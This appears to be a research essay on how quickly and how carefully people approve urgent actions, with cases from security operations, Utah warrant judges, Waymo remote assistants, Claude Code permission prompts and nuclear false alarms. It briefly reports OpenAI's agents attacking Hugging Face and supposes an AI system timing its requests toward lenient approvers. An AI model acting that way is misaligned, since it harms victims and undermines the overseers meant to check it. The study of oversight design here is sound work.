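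In *LLMs in the SOC* (2025), a study led by Australia's national science agency rather than a vendor, Singh and colleagues examined 3,090 questions that 45 security analysts asked a language model over 10 months. The analysts mostly wanted help interpreting commands and other technical data, or help with writing, and seldom used the model to make high-stakes decisions. This suggests that the model mainly shortened reading and checking and left decisions to the analysts. The study covers only what analysts asked, so it doesn't show whether they stopped intruders sooner.

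### What attackers do in seconds

Whether these response times are good enough depends on how fast intruders move. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, reports that criminals took an average of 29 minutes in 2025 to move from their first access to another system, a period it calls "breakout time". The fastest took 27 seconds. The company describes the average as a 65% increase in speed from 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year.

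Mandiant, Google Cloud's intrusion investigation unit, measures a different interval, the time between one criminal group's break-in and its hand-off of access to a second group, which carries out the main attack. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group increasingly installs the second group's software during the break-in, so there is little left to hand over. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, this pattern appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations.

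| Measure | Latest figure | Starts with | Ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, average breakout | 29 minutes | First access | Move to another system |
| CrowdStrike, fastest breakout | 27 seconds | First access | Move to another system |
| Mandiant, median hand-off | 22 seconds | First access | A second group takes over |
| Mandiant, median dwell time | 14 days | First access | Discovery of the intruder |

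The 22 seconds measure the hand-off, not how fast the attack spreads, and the second group may still need minutes or hours to reach another machine. But with a hand-off this fast, a minor-looking alert can no longer safely sit in a queue overnight. Kutscher advises treating routine malware alerts as high-priority signs that a second intrusion is coming. That is sensible, but a team that does this will have many more urgent requests, and ranking saves less time when a large share of the queue is urgent.

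By the earlier estimates, approval takes 92 seconds when an analyst on watch checks the evidence, and about 8 minutes when the analyst has to notice the request first. The next table shows how soon the monitoring software would have to detect the intruder for the analyst's answer to arrive in time in each case. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) is the source for the 4-minute row, and reports that data theft in one intrusion began within 4 minutes of first access.

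| Time until the attacker's next step | Latest detection, 92-second approval | Latest detection, 8-minute approval |
|---|---|---|
| 29 minutes | 27 min 28 s after entry | 21 min after entry |
| 4 minutes | 2 min 28 s after entry | Too late even with instant detection |
| 27 seconds | Too late even with instant detection | Too late even with instant detection |

Against an average criminal intruder, either analyst can be fast enough if detection is prompt. In the 4-minute case, only the analyst on watch can be. Against the fastest intruder, even reading a short brief and accepting it unchecked takes too long, according to the earlier reading-speed estimates. The average breakout time can also mislead, because a few slow intrusions can raise it well above the typical time. The median, or the share of breakouts under 5 minutes, would be more useful for deciding how many analysts to keep on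 watch.

### The claim that people are too slow

Many in the security industry say that human approval can't keep up. At the RSA conference, Google Cloud's chief operating officer said that having a person in the loop is "just too slow when you have an agentic attack", meaning one by AI agents. He cited the breakout time of under 30 seconds mentioned earlier, Witts reports. CrowdStrike's average is nearly 60 times as long. His figure is close to CrowdStrike's fastest case and to Mandiant's hand-off time, so he may have been describing an extreme case or a different measure.

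He concluded that AI has to fight AI. Google, CrowdStrike and Microsoft all sell AI tools for defence, which gives them good reason to put the 27-second figure in the headline and leave out the distribution. The published attack times come from the companies' own investigations and customers, which outsiders can't easily check. That doesn't make the figures wrong, and PayPal's security chief, who buys such tools, also said at the conference that attacks now happen much faster than they used to.

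Kutscher, another Google Cloud executive, gives a less dramatic account of the same period. He writes that Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and that most successful intrusions still came from basic human and systemic failures. Several of his recommendations, such as keeping backups separate from the main network and restricting access to critical systems, would slow an intruder down, giving approvers more time to answer without having to give up the decision. But AI attacks have become more capable since 2025, so his assessment may not hold for 2026.

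The industry's argument is convincing for the fastest intrusions, when no person could answer in time, but it doesn't justify letting software decide everything else. A company could let software disconnect an ordinary machine for 10 minutes while an analyst decides whether to extend the disconnection. The analyst couldn't prevent the first 10 minutes offline, but would have time to consider the rest. Software would still need approval before disconnecting a hospital's patient records, or anything else that people can't do without for 10 minutes.

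### Days before anyone asks

Many intrusions take far longer to detect than a response takes to approve. Mandiant's median dwell time rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025, and was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers who had infiltrated companies. Victims were the first to detect the intrusion in 52% of investigations, and presumably heard about it from someone else in the rest. An intruder who stays hidden for two weeks has had about 20,000 minutes in the network, so shortening approval from 8 minutes to 92 seconds hardly changes the total. It could still matter if detection leads the intruder to speed up.

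Attribution, which means working out who is responsible, can take days as well. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The dates come from OpenAI's own account, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and from press reports:

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | The attack takes place |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses it |
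| 20 | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |

OpenAI reached that conclusion nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended. If stopping the agents had then required a manager's approval, getting it in 92 seconds instead of 8 minutes would have shortened those nine days by about 0.05%.

These dates don't show when Hugging Face first noticed the intruders or shut them out, and a victim can disconnect its servers without knowing who is attacking. OpenAI, however, couldn't contain the agents responsible until it knew they were its own. Faster approval can't remove that delay. Requiring approval before an agent acts avoids it, because a person can see from the agent's request what it is about to do, but only if the agent has to send one.

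## Operating records of judges, robotaxi assistants and software developers

Police in Utah usually need a judge's approval to search a home or a phone, and since 2008 they have been able to request it online. The officer picks a template and fills in an affidavit, a sworn statement of the facts and of what the police want to search. The system alerts the judge on call by email, pager or text message. The judge opens the document and either approves it, which issues a mostly prefilled warrant, or denies it and gives a reason. The legal test is probable cause, roughly a reasonable basis for expecting the search to turn up evidence of a crime.

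The judge is in much the same position as someone approving an AI system's action. The party that wants to act has written the brief, the decision is often urgent, and nobody argues the other side.

*Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025), a Harvard Law Review study of how closely judges look at these requests, analysed nearly all the electronic applications from March 2017 to January 2020. These produced about 33,500 decisions by 119 judges. The system records, to the second, when the officer submits an application, when the judge first opens it and when the judge decides. The researchers could also download the text of approved applications, but not of denied or withdrawn ones.

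| Outcome | Decisions | Fastest tenth, at most | Median review | Mean review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 57 s | 2 min 50 s | 6 min 47 s |
| Denied | 2,195 | 2 min 33 s | 6 min 54 s | 20 min 51 s |
| Withdrawn by the officer | 1,453 | 30 s | 6 min 32 s | 38 min 4 s |
| All | 33,465 | 57 s | 3 min 3 s | 9 min 3 s |

The means exclude 17 reviews that lasted more than 60 hours. Of the applications that were not withdrawn, judges approved 93% at the first attempt and 98% eventually.

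Denials took more than twice as long as approvals. De Figueiredo and colleagues think judges expect to approve and finish quickly if everything looks normal. Part of the difference may be the time judges spend writing a reason, which they have to give only for a denial.

The electronic system probably didn't cause the short reviews. A 1985 study that observed 84 warrant proceedings found a median length of 2 minutes 12 seconds. A backlog of warrants probably didn't cause them either. In 2019, police submitted about 37 applications a day across eight judicial districts. At 9 minutes each, reviewing them would take an average of about 41 minutes per district per day, and about 2 hours 40 minutes in the busiest district. But judges on warrant duty also handle arrest warrants, protective orders and bail decisions, so they may still have been in a hurry.

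### Whether the judges read the applications

The median approved application has 979 words. At Brysbaert's average of 238 words a minute, reading it takes just over 4 minutes, more than a minute longer than the median approval. But only about half the text sets out the facts of the case, and the rest is standard wording, the officer's qualifications and similar material. The median factual part has 465 words and takes just under 2 minutes to read, so a judge who went straight to it would have about 50 seconds left to decide. The typical review time is therefore compatible with a quick but real review.

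Many reviews were much faster than that. Even assuming a very generous reading speed of 650 words a minute, De Figueiredo and colleagues found that a substantial share of approvals were too quick for the judge to have read everything. Some were too quick for the judge to have read even the factual part.

The length of an application also had almost no correlation with the review time (0.069, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). A few very long approvals may be hiding an ordinary relationship. Some took up to 43 hours, presumably with the judge doing something else for most of that time. After accounting for differences between judges, districts and types of crime, the researchers found that 600 extra words went with about one extra minute of review, which is roughly the speed at which people can scan a text for a particular word.

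Judges' reviews were short even when easy cases are left out. Applications to test the blood of suspected drunk drivers are often nearly identical, and judges approved them in a median of 1 minute 58 seconds. Leaving them out raises the median approval time by only 21 seconds, to 3 minutes 11 seconds. Leaving out resubmitted applications raises it by 3 seconds.

The fastest approvals are the clearest evidence that some judges didn't read what they approved. After excluding drunk-driving cases and resubmissions, the researchers counted 1,863 approvals that took a minute or less. These applications were about as long as the others, with a median of 1,008 words. One judge took 46 seconds to approve an application of nearly 2,700 words that asked for permission to enter at night without knocking. To read it all, the judge would have had to read about 3,500 words a minute. Another judge took 39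 seconds to approve a warrant for a rose gold iPhone with a broken screen protector. The officer had typed the phone's description into the field for the place to search, and the judge issued the warrant with the prefilled text, so it didn't name an owner or a location.

De Figueiredo and colleagues also read 231 randomly chosen approved applications and found several with weak grounds. In one, police had found a stolen gun in a car and asked for DNA samples from both people in it, without explaining what the DNA would show. But the researchers couldn't estimate what share of all approvals were mistakes, because there is no agreed list of correct answers.

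Slower reading wouldn't catch every bad request either. In 2020, police in Louisville, Kentucky, shot and killed Breonna Taylor during a raid on her home. According to reports that de Figueiredo and colleagues cite, the judge who approved the warrant signed five in 12 minutes. They also write that investigations later found the officers who applied had lied under oath. A careful judge might well have noticed how little evidence there was, but couldn't have spotted a false statement without another source to check it against. An approver who sees only an AI system's brief also lacks that second source.

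Utah's judiciary rejects the study's conclusions. In a statement to KSL NewsRadio (*Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions*, 2026), it objected to the method and said the data contained inaccuracies, which it had pointed out almost a year before publication. In its own data, the average is about 12 minutes per warrant.

The 12-minute average and the 3-minute median could both be right, because a few very long reviews can raise an average far above the median. The study's average is 9 minutes without the 17 longest reviews and almost 23 minutes with them. An average of 12 minutes therefore wouldn't show that judges take 12 minutes over a typical warrant.

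The quoted statement doesn't identify the inaccuracies. One possible problem came up when the researchers discussed their data with officials. Some judges said that the software had logged them out in the middle of a review. If the clock restarted when they logged back in, some recorded times would be too short. The researchers found no sign of this, but admit that their version of the data might not show it. Other recorded times are certainly too long, because the clock keeps running while a judge takes a phone call.

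### Reaching an approver who is on call

The 3 minutes cover only the review. Approval latency, measured from submission, also includes the time the judge takes to see the alert. Each district typically has one judge on call, for a week, two weeks or a month at a time. Suppose a judge at dinner takes 20 minutes to notice the text message and then 3 minutes to review the application. Doubling the review to 6 minutes would lengthen the officer's total wait by only 13%, so careful reading adds little when most of the delay comes before the review.

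Several officers told the researchers that they sometimes hold back an application until a more favourable judge comes on duty. The choice of judge can matter a lot. In the most extreme cases, a judge's median review took nine or ten times as long as the fastest colleague's in the same district. Some judges approved nearly every application, while others in their district approved less than 80%. An AI system that learns from its approval record could start timing its requests in the same way, even if nobody designed it to. A company with an approver pool could prevent this by assigning requests at random and hiding from the system who is on duty.

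Longer-serving judges were about 13 seconds faster for each year on the bench. They may have become better at spotting weak applications, but they rarely learn whether a search they approved found anything. Experience without such feedback isn't a good reason to trust quick judgements, according to Klein and Kahneman's conditions.

Companies that run online services set targets for how quickly an on-call engineer must start working on a problem. *Site Reliability Engineering*, a 2016 book by Google engineers, gives typical values of 5 minutes for services that users depend on directly and 30 minutes for less urgent systems.

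Even the 5-minute target is slightly too slow for the network defender. If an analyst responds after 5 minutes, takes 77 seconds to check the evidence and waits 5 seconds for the answer to take effect, the whole process takes about 6 minutes 20 seconds, which is longer than the 6-minute decision window. Many responses will be faster than the target, so an on-call analyst might often be in time. But a company that needs an answer within 6 minutes every time has to pay people to sit at the console.

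### Robotaxis that ask for help

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, pays remote assistants to answer questions from its cars. The driving software can send a question when a car meets an ambiguous situation, such as a blocked lane. Some of these questions are confirmation requests, in which a person checks a plan the software has already made. For example, the cars treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and take turns, but the software sometimes requests confirmation from an assistant before the car crosses.

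Waymo described the system in a letter of 17 February 2026, which Senator Markey's office (2026) published. An assistant reviews a car's question, sends an answer and returns to a shared pool, where the next request may come from any car in the fleet. The car can reject the answer, which Waymo calls "advice". Waymo says the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before the assistant replies. By Baum and Laux's definitions, the assistants are usually not in the loop, because the car can decide without them.

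The average time from a car's question to its answer is "a matter of seconds", including transmission and the assistant's review. Transmission adds little, with a median delay in each direction of about 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines, where about half of them work. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If an answer takes 10 seconds, 70 assistants can handle 420 questions a minute, enough for every car to ask one about every 7 minutes.

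Several features of the work make such fast answers possible. The assistants are awake and at their screens, in overlapping shifts that cover the whole day. Many questions are small, such as whether a passenger has left the car dirty. The system sends each question only to someone who has passed a test on that type of question. Waymo also bans personal phones from the room and measures both how often assistants are right and how long they take. An approver deciding whether to disconnect a server faces a broader question and needs more evidence, so the same staffing wouldn't produce answers as quickly.

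The companies check assistants for fatigue and also limit their work. A Waymo assistant who feels tired can log out, and the software immediately stops sending that person questions. Tesla's assistants, who also work from a queue, do 7.5 hours of active work per shift, with two 15-minute breaks and half an hour for lunch. An approver pool could easily adopt such rules, but the letters don't show how much they improve the answers.

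Senator Markey asked for worst-case delays as well as average ones. Waymo's reply gave averages and medians but no worst case, although a blackout two months earlier had shown how long the delays could get.

### The blackout of 20 December 2025

On that day, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the company's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, but that the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests. A backlog formed, and slow answers added to the existing congestion.

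The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) gives a harsher account in its summary of a city hearing in March 2026. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Waymo eventually suspended its service in the area.

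The requests had a common cause, as in the earlier example of an intruder who touches 25 machines. Seventy people can't keep up when a large part of the fleet sends requests about dark traffic lights at once. The surge also slowed answers on the hotline that emergency services use to reach Waymo, so the people who knew which cars were blocking an ambulance had to wait. In one case, the company took almost an hour to respond to the city.

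Stopping is also a much worse default for a whole fleet than for one car, because hundreds of robotaxis waiting for answers can block the streets, while a single one holds up a few drivers. SFCTA's figures don't separate the cars that were waiting for an assistant from those stuck in traffic among the 1,500, so they don't show how much of the disruption the confirmation step caused.

Waymo's main remedy is to have its cars request human confirmation less often. It is giving them information about power outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. The company says it introduced the confirmation checks early on out of caution and is now adjusting them to the size of its fleet. This seems reasonable if the cars already handle dark junctions well, and 7,000 successful crossings are some evidence that they do. Better evidence would be how often assistants rejected a car's plan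 for a dark junction. If they almost never did, the checks added delay and little safety.

Waymo also told the hearing that it had created a triage-type system to prioritize operational problems and given its hotline staff more training. It declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many assistants it has for each car or when it would add capacity. The already public figures of 70 assistants and 3,000 cars are worldwide totals from February, so they don't show how many assistants were available to San Francisco during the blackout. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey has asked the federal road safety agency to investigate the industry's use of remote assistants.

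Pressing the assistants to clear a backlog could do more harm than letting them work slowly if the car doesn't reliably catch their wrong answers. All the companies told Senator Markey that their cars ignore dangerous advice, but his office says a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on this.

### A thousand testers and one dangerous command

Software developers answer approval requests more often than almost anyone else. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, writes programs and runs commands on the developer's computer, including commands that can delete files or send data elsewhere. In manual mode, it shows a permission prompt before running a command, and the developer allows or rejects it. In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for many customers. This mode replaces the prompts with a classifier, an AI system that checks each command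 and blocks the risky ones.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment behind this change. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

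The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, or 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. The missed commands were apparently harder for people to recognize too. Requiring both the classifier and the tester to approve every command would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

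The testers also refused dangerous commands less often later in the session, with refusals falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. If testers who clicked through prompts quickly were more likely to reach 50, that would explain part of the drop.

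Even a real decline isn't necessarily caused by tiredness. Someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. Breaks and shorter shifts help tired people, but someone who has learned to expect every prompt to be safe will keep approving them after a rest. Seeded tests with feedback would probably help that person more, because they make bad requests less rare.

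The low overall figure may have causes other than carelessness. The testers had no files of their own at risk. Some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do damage, or doubted that the command was real, especially if it was unrelated to their task. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it benefits when Claude can work for hours without stopping for approval. The 89% doesn't account for the effect of blocking safe commands. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, finds a blocked command in about 10% of its sessions, but that figure doesn't separate correct blocks from mistaken ones. It would be more convincing if an independent group repeated the test with developers working on their own projects.

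Still, the earlier estimate for Hossain and colleagues' volunteers makes the testers' result believable. Anthropic's testers, who saw one bad request among many good ones, approved 86% of the dangerous commands. The estimate was close to that, at 79%, for volunteers who saw only a short description and rarely refused good requests.

Records of real use support the same conclusion, though less firmly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But developers chose the mode themselves, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, and an AI model judged the harm.

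Many developers have stopped answering prompts. Nearly half of those who use Claude Code from a command line have written a rule that lets certain commands run without approval, and most of these rules are very broad. A rule that allows every Python command, for example, allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote rules mostly chose "ask", but they had only 18 actions to get through. Developers who face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day seem to choose differently. A company that requires approval for every command should check how many of its developers still see the prompts.

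### What an approval rate can show

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click without reading. The experiment supports that view, but the approval rate alone is weak evidence for it.

A company can't tell from the total number of rejections whether its approvers are catching dangerous commands. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. Developers who caught every dangerous command would have a rejection rate only 0.1 percentage points higher than developers who caught none, so both groups could approve about 97% of commands. If developers rejected 3% of commands and caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as the testers did, only about one rejection in 220 would stop a dangerous command. The rest would be rejections of commands that the developer considered unnecessary or didn't want.

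Utah's 98% has a different weakness, because it counts an application as approved even if the judge first sent it back and the officer corrected it. Judges turned down about 6% of first applications, and most applications that failed at first passed later. Sending a request back is useful scrutiny that a final approval rate doesn't show. The 93% for first submissions is more informative, although it may be high partly because officers know what judges expect.

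Comparing approvers with one another reveals more than looking at an overall rate. If other approvers refuse 5% of similar requests, an approver with the same standards would have less than a 1% chance of approving 100 in a row. De Figueiredo and colleagues similarly argue that judges who approve everything may be treating the review as a formality. The comparison works only if the requests are similar. If officers saved weak applications for lenient judges, those judges would refuse more often and look stricter than they are.

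### Fewer and larger decisions

Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task and ask the developer to approve it before starting. Users reject 39% of these plans, 13 times the rate for single prompts, which suggests that they read and consider them. A plan is written in ordinary language, comes before any work has been done, and covers what developers care about most, whether the agent will build the right thing.

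But most rejections of a plan probably mean that the developer wants a different approach, not that they have spotted a danger. Changing direction at that stage takes very little effort. A plan also leaves out details that can make a command dangerous. For example, "Remove the old test files" may be a sensible step, but the command that carries it out may name the wrong folder.

For example, suppose that 40% of dangerous actions are visible in the plan. Reviewers would then have to notice about a third of those to match the 13.6% that testers caught in single prompts. That seems achievable, and one plan takes much less time to review than 50 prompts. But the other 60% of dangerous actions would go ahead with no human check. Anthropic could measure the real figures by repeating its experiment with a dangerous step hidden in a plan.

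Giving approvers fewer, larger decisions leaves them more time to read but doesn't ensure that they use it, as Utah's search warrants show. In a typical district, a judge received only four or five applications a day, each with about four pages of text and serious consequences for the person the police wanted to search. Judges still approved one in ten applications in under a minute.

Combining plans and prompts would probably work better than using either alone. The developer would approve the plan, a classifier would check each command, and the agent would ask again only before an irreversible action. Auto mode already does part of this. Claude sometimes asks the developer after a block, and the software returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still advises developers to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to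 live systems.

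## Case reports from air defence, nuclear warning and targeting

Armed forces have spent decades and a great deal of money on getting urgent decisions to the right person quickly. They keep trained crews on duty around the clock, rehearse briefings and maintain direct lines to commanders. Their cases show how fast approval can be when money is hardly an obstacle, and how approval can still go wrong.

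### From a missile launch to the president's answer

The American procedure for answering a nuclear attack is probably the most rehearsed approval process in the world. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. If the president wants to launch American land-based missiles before the attack destroys them, every step has to fit into that time. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a timetable. Blair, a former missile launch officer, campaigned against keeping the option to launch before the attack lands.

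| Minutes after the Russian launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the heat of the missile's exhaust |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president and recommends a response |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in flight |
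| 10–17 | The president gets updates, deliberates and may consult advisers |
| 17–17.5 | The president gives the order and proves their identity with a code |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon sends the order to the crews |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order and unlock the weapons |
| 22–27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

The president has up to 8 minutes from the start of the briefing to give an answer, and the briefing takes one minute. At about 150 spoken words a minute, the briefer has perhaps 150 words to cover the attack, the possible responses, the civilian deaths they would cause and the recommendation. Other senior advisers may be on the line, but in Blair's account they speak only if the president asks for their views.

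The radars confirm the attack only after this briefing. A president who waits for confirmation has 2 to 7 minutes left. Other estimates of the time for deliberation vary widely. Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* gives 2 to 3 minutes at best, Blair told Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* that it was roughly 6, and NTI, which works to reduce nuclear risks, gives at most 12. The estimates probably differ mostly in how much time they allow for the other steps.

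Missiles from submarines near the coast leave even less time. They can arrive in 15 minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. If the steps after the order still take 5 minutes, the president has to give it by minute 10, just as the briefing ends.

In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (2019), a study that Congress required, Chambers, Warden and colleagues argue that a nuclear response is possible but not the default, and that the president can always refuse to launch and keep gathering information. Blair's own timetable partly supports them. American submarines would start launching at 35 to 40 minutes, after the first warheads had landed, so a president who misses the deadline at minute 17 can still retaliate. The deadline exists because the land-based missiles are vulnerable. Chambers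 and colleagues recommend making nuclear forces and communications more likely to survive an attack, which would make waiting less risky. They also recommend keeping the option of a prompt launch, because they think it deters an attack.

William Odom, a White House military aide, was more sceptical when the Pentagon added this option to its war plan. In a 1979 memo published by the National Security Archive (2019), he wrote that warning systems were "just not good enough" to show whether American missiles were under attack, and that the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos.

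### False alarms in 1979 and 1980

Odom wrote that memo in the autumn of 1979. On 9 November, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet attack because a test scenario had got into the live warning system. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) reports that the display, unlike earlier false warnings, had the unmistakable signs of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missiles.

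Officers at two other command posts noticed problems within 60 seconds because they had their own connections to the sensors. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, passed on Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation for President Carter. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and showed none, and the satellites showed no launches. Brown reported that officers had conclusively rejected the warning in less than six minutes. Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes.

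Two more false alarms followed in June 1980. Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated them for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. A faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment was randomly replacing zeros with 2s in messages reporting the number of missiles in the air.

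The crews had three reasons to disbelieve the warning. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't develop as they would in an attack, and different command posts saw different numbers. When Strategic Air Command phoned NORAD, the staff had no sign of a launch. They couldn't see the false numbers because NORAD had no display of what it was sending to others. NORAD later added one. Strategic Air Command had required its duty officer to alert the bombers at any sign of an attack. It changed its rules so that, under most conditions, he first compares NORAD's data with the sensors'.

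In both years, officers could check the warning against separate sensor feeds, much as an approver could check a misleading brief against raw logs. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that people normally don't know how an AI system reached its assessment, so they can't be certain that it is correct. An AI system that merged satellite and radar data into one estimate might well be more accurate than either sensor. But if officers saw only the estimate, they would miss the disagreements between screens that exposed the faulty chip.

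The military also gained time by taking steps it could reverse. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts that in 1979, ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. In June 1980, bomber crews started their engines and then shut them down. Hart and Goldwater considered this prudent, since the bombers would have had only minutes to escape a real attack. But the other side may also see such preparations. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

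Individuals had fewer resources than the command posts. A report of a submarine-launched missile off Oregon once woke Odom at home. He later said it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*. In a better-known story, Odom phoned his boss, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 3 a.m. to report 2,200 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski was about to call the president when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The story comes from a memoir by Robert Gates, who heard it from Brzezinski. Its details should be treated with some caution, because the National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980.

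### Petrov's hunch

Stanislav Petrov was in command of a Soviet early-warning bunker shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983 (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). The satellite system reported an American missile launch and then four more. RFE/RL reports that his orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command, but he judged it to be a false alarm.

Petrov later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, and that he doubted the satellite system. Ground radars, which he considered more reliable, showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today. He had good grounds for doubting the satellite system, since he spent most of his time fine-tuning its software and it had entered service before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018).

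The radars couldn't have helped much at first, because they would have detected real missiles only minutes after the alarm began. Petrov's first judgement must have rested mainly on what he already knew, and the continued lack of radar detections then supported it. An approver who knew nothing about the software would have had much less reason to doubt the alarm.

But his reasoning about the number of missiles would have failed in November 1979, when the false display showed hundreds. Knowing what a real attack looks like protects better against a random fault than against a realistic test scenario or a deliberate forgery.

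It is also uncertain how much depended on him. RFE/RL suggests that passing on the warning would have led to a counterstrike and probably full nuclear war. That assumes Soviet leaders were ready to launch on a warning alone, but they had built their forces mainly to absorb an attack and then retaliate.

### What the famous alarms leave out

Cases like these show that a failure is possible and how it unfolded, but not how often it happens. People study the alarms that nearly led to disaster and forget the ones that an officer dismissed before breakfast. Hart and Goldwater's report is unusual because it also counts the ordinary ones. Officers held conferences of increasing seniority as a warning became more serious:

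| Conference, January 1979 to June 1980 | Number held |
|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment, with senior commanders | 4 |
| Missile attack, with the president | 0 |

The routine conferences dealt with harmless launches, other sources of heat and changes to the sensors. Possible threats came up about once every four days, but none reached the president through this process. This is a better record than the two famous alarms suggest. However, 147 correct answers in a row are still consistent with an error rate of up to 2%, at 95% confidence. For the four most serious warnings alone, the upper limit is 53%.

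Every warning was also false, so an officer who dismissed all of them without looking would have had a perfect record. The history of false alarms therefore can't show whether crews would recognize a real attack. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers who handled the June alarms so well could have dealt with a real attack that began with erroneous data.

The same warning can also call for a different response in a crisis. Four threat assessment conferences in 18 months is about one every 137 days. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, a warning serious enough to prompt a conference has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of being real. If high tensions raise the daily chance of an attack to 1%, the chance that the warning is real rises to 58%. If a second, independent sensor that would detect 99% of attacks shows nothing, that 58% falls to just over 1%.

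These probabilities are illustrative, but they show why the political scientist Scott Sagan objected to official reassurances. According to the National Security Archive's 2012 account, he argued that officers might have reacted more dangerously if the same alarms had come during a confrontation or a Soviet missile test. Independent sensors are most valuable in those conditions, when an officer's expectation that the alarm is false no longer offers much protection.

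### The Vincennes and the Patriots

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. While the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The airliner had taken off 27 minutes late. It was in the commercial flight corridor at 12,000 feet and wasn't descending, according to Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*.

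The official inquiry, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988), found that about 3 minutes 40 seconds passed between the captain first learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The ship's computers correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but members of the crew told the captain that it was descending towards them.

That was almost three times the 77 seconds estimated earlier for reading a brief and checking two log extracts, and reading one altitude takes only a moment. But the captain was also directing a gun battle, and he relied on his crew's reports, which worked like a decision brief. The reports were wrong, and the evidence that contradicted them was on a screen in the same room.
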